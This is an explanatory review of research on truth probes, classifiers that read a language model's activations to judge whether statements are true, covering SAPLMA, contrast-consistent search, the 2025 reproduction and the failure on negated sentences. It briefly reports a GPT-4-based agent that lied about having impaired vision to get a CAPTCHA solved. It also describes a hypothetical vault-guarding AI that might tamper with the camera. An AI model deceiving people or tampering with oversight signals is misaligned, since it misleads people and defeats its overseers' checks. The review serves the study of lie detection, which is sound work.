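# Truth Probes in Language Models: The 2023 Results and How They Held Up

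## What is a truth probe, and what led up to the 2023 work?

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true, using only the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train the probe on statements labelled true or false, then test whether it classifies new statements correctly. Between April and October 2023, four research groups reported that such probes, or similar methods, worked on the open models of the time, and some presented the result as a way to detect lies. A working truth probe would be valuable because people could check a model without relying on its output. Since June 2023, researchers have disputed whether these probes detect truth itself or something that correlates with truth in the test sentences.

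### Inside a language model

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, and each of its layers in turn updates these lists. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, worked with two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, that each have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

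Each layer computes an update from the activation it receives and adds it to that activation. Each token's running total across layers is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Part of what each layer adds comes from its attention heads, which move information between tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write this step as

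x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ Attₕ(Pₕ x)

Here x is a token's activation as it enters the layer, and the sum runs over the heads. For each head, Pₕ compresses the activation to a shorter list of numbers, Attₕ mixes in information from other tokens, and Qₕ expands the result back to full length. The rest of the layer, a small neural network that processes each token separately, then adds its output. Because these contributions add up, a researcher can isolate one head and examine what information its output contains.

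In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. When a model processes "The Earth is round", the activation at "The" can't contain information about "round", but the activation at the end of the sentence can reflect all of it. Truth probes therefore usually read the last token, which is often the full stop.

### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings and leave the network unchanged. A linear probe computes

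p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight from the list w, sums the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function converts the total to a number p between 0 and 1, which users treat as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for statements labelled true and low for those labelled false.

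Suppose, with invented values, that each activation has only two numbers and that training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Given the sentence "Paris is in France", the model produces the activation (1.5, 0.5). The total is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the probe labels the sentence true. For "Paris is in Japan", the activation is (−0.5, 1). The total is −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, and sigmoid(−2.5) is about 0.08, so the probe labels the sentence false.

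Plotted on graph paper, the two activations are points and w is an arrow along which the probe measures them. Researchers call this arrow a truth direction if true and false statements in general separate along it. Training is one way to find such a direction. Another is to take the vector from the average false activation to the average true one, here (2, −0.5), which is called the mass-mean direction. Some probes are not linear, such as Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, which is a small neural network with three hidden layers.

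### What a probe's score means

A perfect score on the training statements proves very little. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can reproduce any labelling of 4,097 statements, even a random one, unless their activations happen to line up in some special way. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has only 6,084 sentences. Researchers therefore test probes on statements held back from training. Li and colleagues trained on four fifths of their examples and tested on the rest. Azaria and Mitchell held back a whole topic at a time, so a probe trained on topics such as cities and companies had to judge sentences about animals. This is a harder test because cues specific to one topic no longer help.

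If half the test statements are true and half false, a probe that guesses at random scores about 50%, and so does one that labels everything true. A score of 50% on such balanced data therefore carries no information. If 80% of the statements were true, labeling everything true would score 80%. A score well below 50% on balanced data is informative, because the probe must have found a difference between the two groups but reversed the labels.

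Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the probe labels a statement true. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes that dependence. The curve plots the share of true statements that the probe labels true against the share of false ones that it labels true, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.55 and 0.52, a threshold of 0.5 labels all six true, for an accuracy of 50%. But the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

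A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, and the detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 10% of honest statements, only about one in twelve of the statements it flags is a lie.

A probe can score well on held-out data even if the model doesn't use what the probe found. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls this a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, so it may detect a property that plays no part in the model's predictions. The review also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels. Linear probes mostly could not learn these labels, but non-linear ones often could, which suggests that part of a non-linear probe's accuracy may be memorisation. Alain and Bengio had found earlier that a probe can do well even on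 a network that has learned nothing. On a digit-recognition task, the random features of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Why look for truth inside a model?

Some of a model's false statements reflect ignorance, but others do not appear to. Li and colleagues point out that a model may answer a question wrongly in one context and correctly in another, and cite earlier work in which models evaluated their own answers with high accuracy.

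Azaria and Mitchell offer a reason to expect a trace of this in the activations. A model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to continue by calling the idea an old misconception, and to do so it needs some internal signal that the sentence is false. It may still write the false sentence because it generates one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. Few true endings remain once a text begins "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, though it is one of the two largest. This argument makes an internal signal plausible, but it leaves open whether the signal tracks truth or something else, such as whether people commonly dispute the sentence.

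It is more worrying when a model states a falsehood to achieve a goal. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a test in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to have impaired vision. The agent's private notes included the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot". The lie could be detected from those notes, but a method that reads activations would not need them.

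In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, but the video wouldn't show it. The report's title names the general problem, which is how to get that knowledge out of the system.

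One natural solution is to add a component, which the report calls a reporter, that takes the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on easy cases where they know the answer and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. But a reporter that works out what a human watching the video would believe would do equally well in training. It would be right in every easy case and wrong whenever the tampering was good enough to fool people. A truth probe trained on human labels is a very simple reporter and has the same problem, because "true" and "what people believe to be true" give the same labels on uncontroversial facts.

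### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022), the direct forerunner of the 2023 work, tried to do without human labels. It started from a logical property of truth, that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the correct answer to a question. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The model processes both texts, called a contrast pair, and CCS records the activations.

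The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with truth. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. It then trains a linear probe p to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

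L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises this. If both texts get 0.5, the total loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If they get 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, so training favours the more confident probe. Swapping the two values, to 0.2 and 0.9, gives the same loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but cannot determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups and kept the better, so the accuracy of CCS can never fall below 50%.

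They tested six models on ten datasets. The averages below leave out one model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the datasets.

| Method | Average of five models | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with answers balanced between the two options | 67.2% | 56.0% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 61.7% |
| CCS trained on all ten datasets together | 71.5% | 62.1% |
| Linear probe trained with correct labels | 83.7% | 78.1% |

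CCS beat direct questioning by four points without using any labels. The GPT-J column mattered most for later work because GPT-J was the only decoder-only model in the study. Like chatbots and the models in the 2023 studies, it processes text strictly from left to right and predicts the next token. CCS reached 62.1% on GPT-J, which is not far above chance. The labelled probe reached 78.1% on the same model, so the activations held usable information, and CCS missed much of it.

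Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). The model seems to have kept its knowledge even when it gave wrong answers, but a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues did not test lying because they knew of no existing set-up for doing so. "Truth" in these datasets often meant the right label for a task, such as whether a film review is positive.

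As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes, CCS implicitly assumes that the most prominent difference left within the pairs after the subtraction step is the model's knowledge, but it may be something else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt CCS with plain sentences and their negations and got results close to chance.

Azaria and Mitchell objected that CCS can't be used to check a model's statements as it writes them, because it needs each statement reworded as a question and training data from the same topic, so they returned to using labeled data. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether directions like those CCS finds affect what a model writes or are merely correlated with truth.

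### The 2023 works in order

- 26 April 2023: Azaria and Mitchell publish SAPLMA, which classifies statements as true or false from a model's activations.
- June 2023: Li and colleagues publish inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on every attention head and then shifts the activations of the best ones while the model writes its answer.
- 30 June 2023: Levinstein and Herrmann publish the first rebuttal, aimed at both SAPLMA and CCS.
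- October 2023: Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extract directions for concepts such as honesty and use them to monitor and steer models.
- October 2023: Marks and Tegmark report evidence that models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction in activation space.

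## Can a classifier tell from a model's activations that a statement is false?

A classifier can usually tell from a model's activations whether a short factual sentence is false. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) on sentences about five topics and tested it on a sixth. It labelled 71% of the sentences correctly from the activations of OPT-6.7b and 83% from those of Llama 2 7B. It did worse on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, which people would most want to check. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results and found an even larger drop on bigger sets of model-written sentences.

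### Why a model may write a sentence it could recognise as false

Azaria and Mitchell expected a model's activations to contain information about whether a statement is true, because that information would help the model predict what comes next. They give three reasons why a model might still write a false sentence, none of which involves an intention to deceive.

A model can state a falsehood because it cannot take back a token, as with the sentence about Pluto. The same problem produces "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger". Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so the words "the republic of" had already ruled out the correct ending. A model can also begin a sentence that requires a fact it never learned. After "Tiztoutine has a population of" it must produce a number, and if the figure was not in its training text, it can only guess.

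True endings may also split the probability among themselves. Suppose a sentence has six correct endings, each with a probability of 10%, and one wrong ending with 15%. The correct endings total 60%, but a program that always picks the most likely ending picks the wrong one. Finally, many systems draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and sometimes draw one that makes the statement false.

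When the model guesses a population, it has no information that the number is wrong, so its activations are very unlikely to contain a sign of the error. A classifier has a better chance when random sampling picked the wrong word, because the model may have given most of the probability to the right one, and its activations could plausibly contain a sign of the error.

### The sentences and the classifier

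Azaria and Mitchell needed sentences that were clearly true or false, covered several separate topics and relied on facts from the models' training text. They found no such dataset, so they built one of 6,084 sentences. Five of its six topics come from tables, such as a list of the chemical elements with each one's symbol, atomic number and standard state. For a true sentence, they put an item's name and one of its properties into a fixed template, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For a false one, they took the property from a different, randomly chosen row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If that row held the same value, they drew again.

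For the sixth topic, scientific facts, the researchers asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers removed 48 facts that at least one checker had questioned.

Row swapping makes true and false sentences share the same templates and draw on the same values, so a classifier can't succeed just by learning that certain words mark false sentences. But some of the false sentences are so absurd that a classifier might separate them from true ones by their oddness alone. One describes a whale with a tubular snout and large ears that digs for termites, and Servedio and colleagues quote another about a zebra that flies.

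SAPLMA takes the activation x at the last token of the sentence and passes it through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

h₃ = ReLU(W₃h₂ + b₃)

p = sigmoid(w·h₃ + b)

Each unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant, as a linear probe does, and the ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. This lets the network learn boundaries that a linear probe cannot. The network has about 1.1 million parameters.

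Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier for five epochs (passes through the training sentences) and did not tune its settings. They trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of each model. For each held-out topic, they trained three times from different random starting weights and averaged the accuracies.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar topics

The table shows the best layer for each model next to three baselines.

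| Held-out topic | Sentences | SAPLMA, Llama 2 7B (layer 16) | SAPLMA, OPT-6.7b (layer 20) | Classifier on BERT | Asking OPT-6.7b, three examples | OPT-6.7b, "It is true that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 92.2% | 81.3% | 53.6% | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| Inventions | 876 | 89.4% | 72.7% | 55.4% | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 69.4% | 62.0% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 77.7% | 60.6% | 52.3% | 56.5% | 48.5% |
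| Companies | 1,200 | 86.6% | 81.2% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 68.8% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 82.5% | 68.2% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 58.4% |
| Average | | 83.0% | 71.0% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 55.9% |

The baseline is a classifier of SAPLMA's design that reads each sentence's representation in BERT, an older and smaller language model. Its 54% accuracy suggests that the sentences contain few clues that a weaker model could pick up and apply across topics.

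The next baseline prompts OPT-6.7b to judge whether a sentence is true. Accuracy never exceeded 52% with plain questions, so Azaria and Mitchell added three labelled sentences from the test topic to the prompt, which SAPLMA did not have. The model tended to answer "true", so they divided the probability of "true" by that of "false" and counted a sentence as true if this ratio was above average. Accuracy was still only 54%, and using five examples did not improve it. The last baseline compares the sentence's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that".

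The activations of OPT-6.7b therefore contained information that direct questions did not bring out. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, but it covers only one model, which was weak at answering questions. The paper has no such baselines for Llama 2, so it's unclear how close to the 83% that model could have come by answering direct questions.

The headline figures of 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2 are averages for the best of five layers. The worst layers averaged 64% and 71%. Azaria and Mitchell compared the layers on the test topics rather than on separate data, which slightly inflates the best figures. But Llama 2's accuracy rose steadily from layer 32 back to layer 16, the earliest they tried, so an earlier layer might have done better.

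Accuracy also varied by topic, from 69% to 92% for Llama 2. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text contains a lot about cities and companies but less about elements and most animals, though they did not test this. Servedio and colleagues point to sentences with few possible answers, which may be easier to classify. For example, an element's standard state has only three possible values, and some of the city sentences state only that a name belongs to a city or to a country.

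To check that SAPLMA had not memorised its roughly 5,000 training sentences, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random and trained it again. Using activations from OPT's layer 20, SAPLMA matched only 62.5% of the shuffled training labels, compared with 86.4% of the correct ones. Short training is a likelier cause of the low score than Azaria and Mitchell's explanation, that the network lacks the capacity to memorise the data fully. A network of this size could probably memorise 5,000 labels if it trained for more than five epochs. Either way, the correct labels followed a pattern in the activations that the random labels did not. Part of that pattern seems specific to the training topics, because accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71% on new ones.

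### Sentences the model wrote itself

Azaria and Mitchell also tested sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, which is the test closest to the claim in their title. They gave the model a true sentence from outside the dataset and had it generate the next one, always taking the most probable token. Removing output that made no factual claim left 245 sentences. Three people checked these by searching the web and agreed about 98% of the time. The majority judged 48.6% of the sentences true. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on all six topics of the original dataset, 14 times for each layer, and then used it to classify the new sentences.

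| Layer of OPT-6.7b | Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | AUROC | Accuracy, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.7% | 0.66 | 65.0% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 0.72 | 65.9% |
| 24 | 61.3% | 0.74 | 69.9% |
| 28 | 63.6% | 0.76 | 71.3% |
| 32 | 61.9% | 0.76 | 70.5% |

At the normal threshold, accuracy was between 60% and 64% for layers 20 to 32. SAPLMA labelled about 70% of the sentences true, although fewer than half were. It ranked the sentences better than it labelled them (see the AUROC column), so Azaria and Mitchell set aside 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which was between 0.81 and 0.91 depending on the layer. The best accuracy on the rest was 71%. But tuning the threshold requires labelled examples of the model's own writing, so the tuned classifier no longer learns only from tables. With only about 170 sentences left for testing, the margin of error on the 71% is also large, at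 roughly seven points either way.

Azaria and Mitchell offer two explanations for the weaker result. Some of the new sentences were ambiguous. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it is true in winter. SAPLMA may also label any plausible sentence as true, which would be a serious defect because the false sentences a language model generates are usually plausible.

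GPT-4 correctly marked 84.4% of the same sentences as true or false when given them 30 at a time. It had no access to OPT's activations, and presumably did better because it knew more facts. So a user in 2023 who wanted to catch OPT's errors would have done better to ask a stronger model. The comparison is weaker evidence against an internal signal in OPT. If OPT lacks the information needed to identify an error, no probe can find a sign of it, so the highest possible score on these sentences may be well below 100%.

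### Classifier output and sentence probability

A model assigns every sentence a probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities. SAPLMA would add little if it only reproduced this number. To show that it doesn't, Azaria and Mitchell list the probability and SAPLMA's score for 17 sentences outside their dataset, three of them about the shape of the Earth.

| Sentence | Correct label | Probability from OPT-6.7b | SAPLMA output (layer 28) |
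|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | False | 5.27 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.034 |
| The world is round and rotates | True | 2.96 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.619 |
| The Earth is flat like a pancake | False | 3.88 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 |

OPT gives "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of the true sentence. The phrase is short and probably appears several times in the training text. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long sentences score low whether they are true or not. Misspellings also lower the probability. OPT gives "Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player" a tiny probability, but SAPLMA still rates it true at 0.71.

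With a threshold of 0.5, SAPLMA classifies 16 of the 17 sentences correctly. It misclassifies "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player. Using the same layer, it classified only 64% of OPT's own sentences correctly, so the 17 examples illustrate how the two numbers differ but don't show how accurate SAPLMA is. It correctly classifies "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", but Levinstein and Herrmann found within months that the method does not generalise to negated sentences.

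### Did the study measure lying?

In its work on lie detection, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts a model's statement as a lie only if it is false and the model knows it is false. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* tests only the first condition. In the main experiment, the models read sentences made from tables and asserted nothing. OPT did write the 245 sentences, but it was given no reason to mislead anyone, and the labels came from web searches. Nobody checked whether OPT had better information than it wrote down, for example about sunshine in Lima. The study therefore tested whether a classifier could detect false statements, and Azaria and Mitchell describe it that way in the abstract of their first version, which already had "lying" in its title.

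Azaria and Mitchell argue that a classifier that works on a topic it has never seen must be extracting the model's "internal belief." But a feature that merely correlates with truth could carry over to new topics just as well, so this success doesn't establish that the model knows a statement is false.

### The 2025 reproduction

Servedio and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with code that Azaria and Mitchell supplied on request. They used the published dataset because they could not regenerate the false sentences, which the original program had picked at random without a fixed seed. They trained 20 classifiers per layer. Average accuracy was 82.8% at Llama 2's layer 16 (originally 83.0%) and 71.1% at OPT's layer 20 (originally 71.0%). On OPT's 245 sentences, the best accuracy with a tuned threshold was 72.6%, a point higher than in 2023.

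Servedio and colleagues then questioned whether the dataset was a fair test of a model's ability to judge its own statements. Its sentences follow rigid templates, and the models would never have written many of them. The tables also include facts that a model may not have learned, and whose truth it therefore couldn't represent. The team built two new kinds of dataset to address these problems.

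The first keeps the tables but makes the false sentences plausible. It uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is per token according to a model. For each true sentence, the researchers put every other value from the table into the template and computed the perplexity of each version with the model under test. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. They then drew one false version at random from those with a perplexity at most 10% higher than the true one's, favouring lower values. For example, a sentence that had given tantalum the symbol Cs now gave it Tm. The filtering cut the five table-based topics from 5,472 sentences to about 1,600 for each model. The researchers dropped scientific facts because they had no table.

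The other dataset consists of the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer quiz questions from TriviaQA ten times each, in full sentences. GPT-4o mini marked each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly about half the time, assuming that the model had some knowledge of the fact but did not state it reliably. Llama 2, for instance, sometimes wrote that Guinevere was married to Arthur and sometimes that Lancelot was her husband. This gave about 5,000 sentences per model from 14 quiz websites. They trained SAPLMA on the sentences from 13 websites and had it classify those from the remaining one.

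The table shows the best layer in each test. In the first two rows, SAPLMA trained on the original sentences from other topics.

| Test sentences | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, five table-based topics | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Same topics with plausible false sentences | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| The model's own TriviaQA answers | 59.4% | 58.3% |

When the false sentences were plausible, SAPLMA kept about three quarters of its lead over guessing on Llama 2 and two thirds on OPT. These false sentences were often less surprising to the model than the true ones, so oddness can't explain the remaining accuracy. Servedio and colleagues take this as support for the original hypothesis. The loss varied by topic. On animals, SAPLMA's accuracy on Llama 2 fell from 79% to 58%, so much of its original accuracy there may have come from detecting oddness, although only 116 animal sentences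 were left to test.

On the models' own answers, only about a third of the lead remained, and tuning the threshold did not help. Individual verdicts often depended on wording. SAPLMA rated "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" true with a score of 0.79, but gave the false version with cow's milk 0.85. The correct fact stated in a different order got 0.49, which counted as false. Servedio and colleagues repeated the test with answers to questions from TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. Scores were between 48% and 54% on TruthfulQA and between 40% and 56% on SQuAD 2.0, though some of the SQuAD topics had fewer than 60 sentences.

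The test is hard by design, because the filter removes every question that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and these are probably the easier cases for a classifier. Some of GPT-4o mini's labels may also be wrong, which would lower the scores. Servedio and colleagues would have liked people to check the labels more thoroughly.

### Tests on newer models

Results on newer models depend heavily on the design of the test. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods for detecting false or unsupported output on 17 datasets, using four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. SAPLMA was among the strongest, averaging an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering and 0.86 to 0.93 on a task in which models call software tools. As in the TriviaQA test, the models had written the answers themselves. But SAPLMA was trained and tested on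 parts of the same dataset, and questions that were easy or hopeless for the models were not filtered out. A classifier can score well on such data partly by recognising which questions are hard for the model, and this may explain much of the difference from the 2025 result.

The small neural network may not have been necessary. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared one with a linear probe on three models and four datasets, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. On TruthfulQA both scored between 0.90 and 0.93, far above the near-chance accuracy that Servedio and colleagues found. But Aiersilan's models only read correct and incorrect answers supplied by the benchmark, while the models in Servedio and colleagues' 2025 test had written the answers.

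Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured how well probes work on data unlike their training data. Their score measures how well a method picks out unreliable answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect selection. On short answers by Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.63 when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Its score fell to 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and to 0.32 after training on one dataset from a different task. SAPLMA still held up better than most of the newer, more complicated probes in the comparison.

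The simplest baseline, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, needs no training and did better on unfamiliar data, scoring 0.57. Azaria and Mitchell had good reason to reject raw probability for comparing unrelated sentences of different lengths, but it seems to be a better guide when a model gives short answers to questions. Neither method worked well on long answers. Stacey and colleagues found that the probability baseline was at chance on them, and that SAPLMA fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.03 after training on a mixture of other datasets. SAPLMA carried over better to new kinds of long answers when another language model had graded the training examples.

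## Why did the classifier fail on sentences containing "not"?

SAPLMA's training sentences were nearly all affirmative. In many models, part of the pattern that separates true affirmative sentences from false ones reverses when a sentence contains "not", so a classifier that relies on this pattern can label true negated sentences false and false ones true. Levinstein and Herrmann reported the failure in June 2023. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained it geometrically in *Truth is Universal* (2024) and showed how to avoid it.

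### The rebuilt classifier

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, about five times the size of the models in the original study. They kept the classifier's design and still held back one topic at a time. They also used a seventh dataset, 10,000 sentences about capital cities, which Azaria and Mitchell gave them. They trained on layers 52, 56 and 60, using the token just before the full stop because early tests showed little difference between that token and the full stop itself. For each dataset and layer, they trained ten classifiers and reported the most accurate.

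The rebuilt classifier did well on the original kind of sentence. At layer 56 it scored 73% on animals, 77% on companies, 79% on elements, 82% on scientific facts, 83% on inventions and 88% on cities. It scored 97% on capitals, but that dataset overlaps heavily with the one on cities.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated sentences from two of the topics. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false. About half of the sentences in each new set were true.

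They ran two tests on each negated set. In the first test, they trained the classifier only on the original datasets for the other topics. In the second, they trained it on all seven original datasets, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on the negated sentences from the other topic. For the test on negated facts, those were 550 negated sentences about companies.

| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
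|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, with negated companies added to training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, with negated facts added to training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Five of the six scores in the first test were below 50%. The extra training raised all six, but only to between 53% and 63%.

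### What a score of 37% reveals

Reversing the verdicts of a classifier that scores 37% would raise its accuracy to 63%. The low score is therefore evidence that the activations for negated facts contained usable information, even though the classifier labeled most of those sentences incorrectly.

The size of the error helps narrow down what the classifier had learned. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might pick up instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation". A classifier that had learned exactly this property would label every negated sentence false and score 50%. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would treat "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as the affirmative sentence and be wrong wherever it had been right before, so 82% on facts would become 18% on negated facts. The actual scores of 37% to 41% lie between these two, which suggests a partial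 reversal.

The evidence from the sentences about companies is weaker. With 550 sentences, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the 46% accuracy at layer 56 is hard to tell apart from guessing. At layer 60, accuracy was above 50%.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. They gave particular weight to the second test because its training data included every test fact in affirmative form and hundreds of other negated sentences. But the affirmative versions may have hurt, because a classifier that has learned that "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together in a true sentence will get the negated version wrong unless it has also learned what "not" does. In the test on facts, the 550 negated examples were also only about 3% of the training set, which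 contained some 16,000 affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, but their deeper, conceptual objection is that labelled data can never rule out every property that coincides with truth.

### The same problem in contrast-consistent search

Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt CCS, which trains without labels on pairs of texts that cannot both be true. They paired plain sentences with their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Burns and colleagues had used longer, more structured texts, such as film reviews with a claim about the reviewer's opinion attached. The rebuilt probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was 50% to 57%, and a CCS probe cannot score below 50%.

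At layer 56, the probe had become a detector of the word "not". Its average output was 0.990 for sentences without the word and 0.012 for sentences with it. These outputs give a low CCS loss because the two probabilities in a pair add up to about 1, which makes the consistency loss almost zero, and the smaller one is close to 0, which makes the confidence loss almost zero too. Since only about half of the affirmative sentences were true, the probe's accuracy was 56.8%. At layer 52, the averages were 0.389 and 0.601, so the probe there had found some other way to reach a low loss, and its accuracy was 50.2%.

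Levinstein and Herrmann followed the CCS step of subtracting each group's average activation, and also divided by the standard deviation, as Burns and colleagues had done. With a linear probe, the subtraction rules out a pure "not" detector, because once both groups have the same average activation, no weighted sum can be high for every sentence in one group and low for every sentence in the other. But these outputs came from a small neural network with 100 hidden units, which can use differences that remain after the averages match.

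Linear probes did no better. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, an online summary of the paper, reports that they scored 53% to 56%, with losses of only 0.002 to 0.004. These probes could not have been simple detectors of "not", so they must have met the objective using another feature unrelated to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann expected that someone could find a better way to hide the grammar, but doubted that this would solve the general problem.

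### Did the test treat the method fairly?

Readers of the online summary objected to the choice of layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had picked late ones because they expected a model to judge a sentence only after processing its grammar and word meaning. One reader replied that late layers deal mostly with individual tokens and that middle layers handle more abstract features. Another reported that the best probe on Llama-3.3-70B used layer 22 of 80. Azaria and Mitchell's results support the objection, since accuracy on Llama 2 was highest at the earliest layer they tried, halfway through the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer, so three layers near the end of a network are a poor sample of all 60.

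Choosing a better layer does not always solve the problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the layer of Llama-2-7B at which true and false statements were easiest to separate, which was near the middle. Its probes still failed to carry over from affirmative to negated sentences on every topic.

Reporting the best of ten classifiers is a smaller problem. It inflates the high scores on affirmative sentences by an unknown amount, but it cannot explain the low scores on negated ones. If Levinstein and Herrmann also selected the best classifier on the negated sets, the typical one did even worse than the table shows.

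The classifier may have failed because the model itself handled negation poorly. If a model's activations barely change when a sentence gains a "not", no probe can recover the difference. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong et al., 2023) tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on a range of negation benchmarks and found that the models were often insensitive to negation and failed to reason with it. LLaMA-30b is not among the models the paper names, but it dates from the same period.

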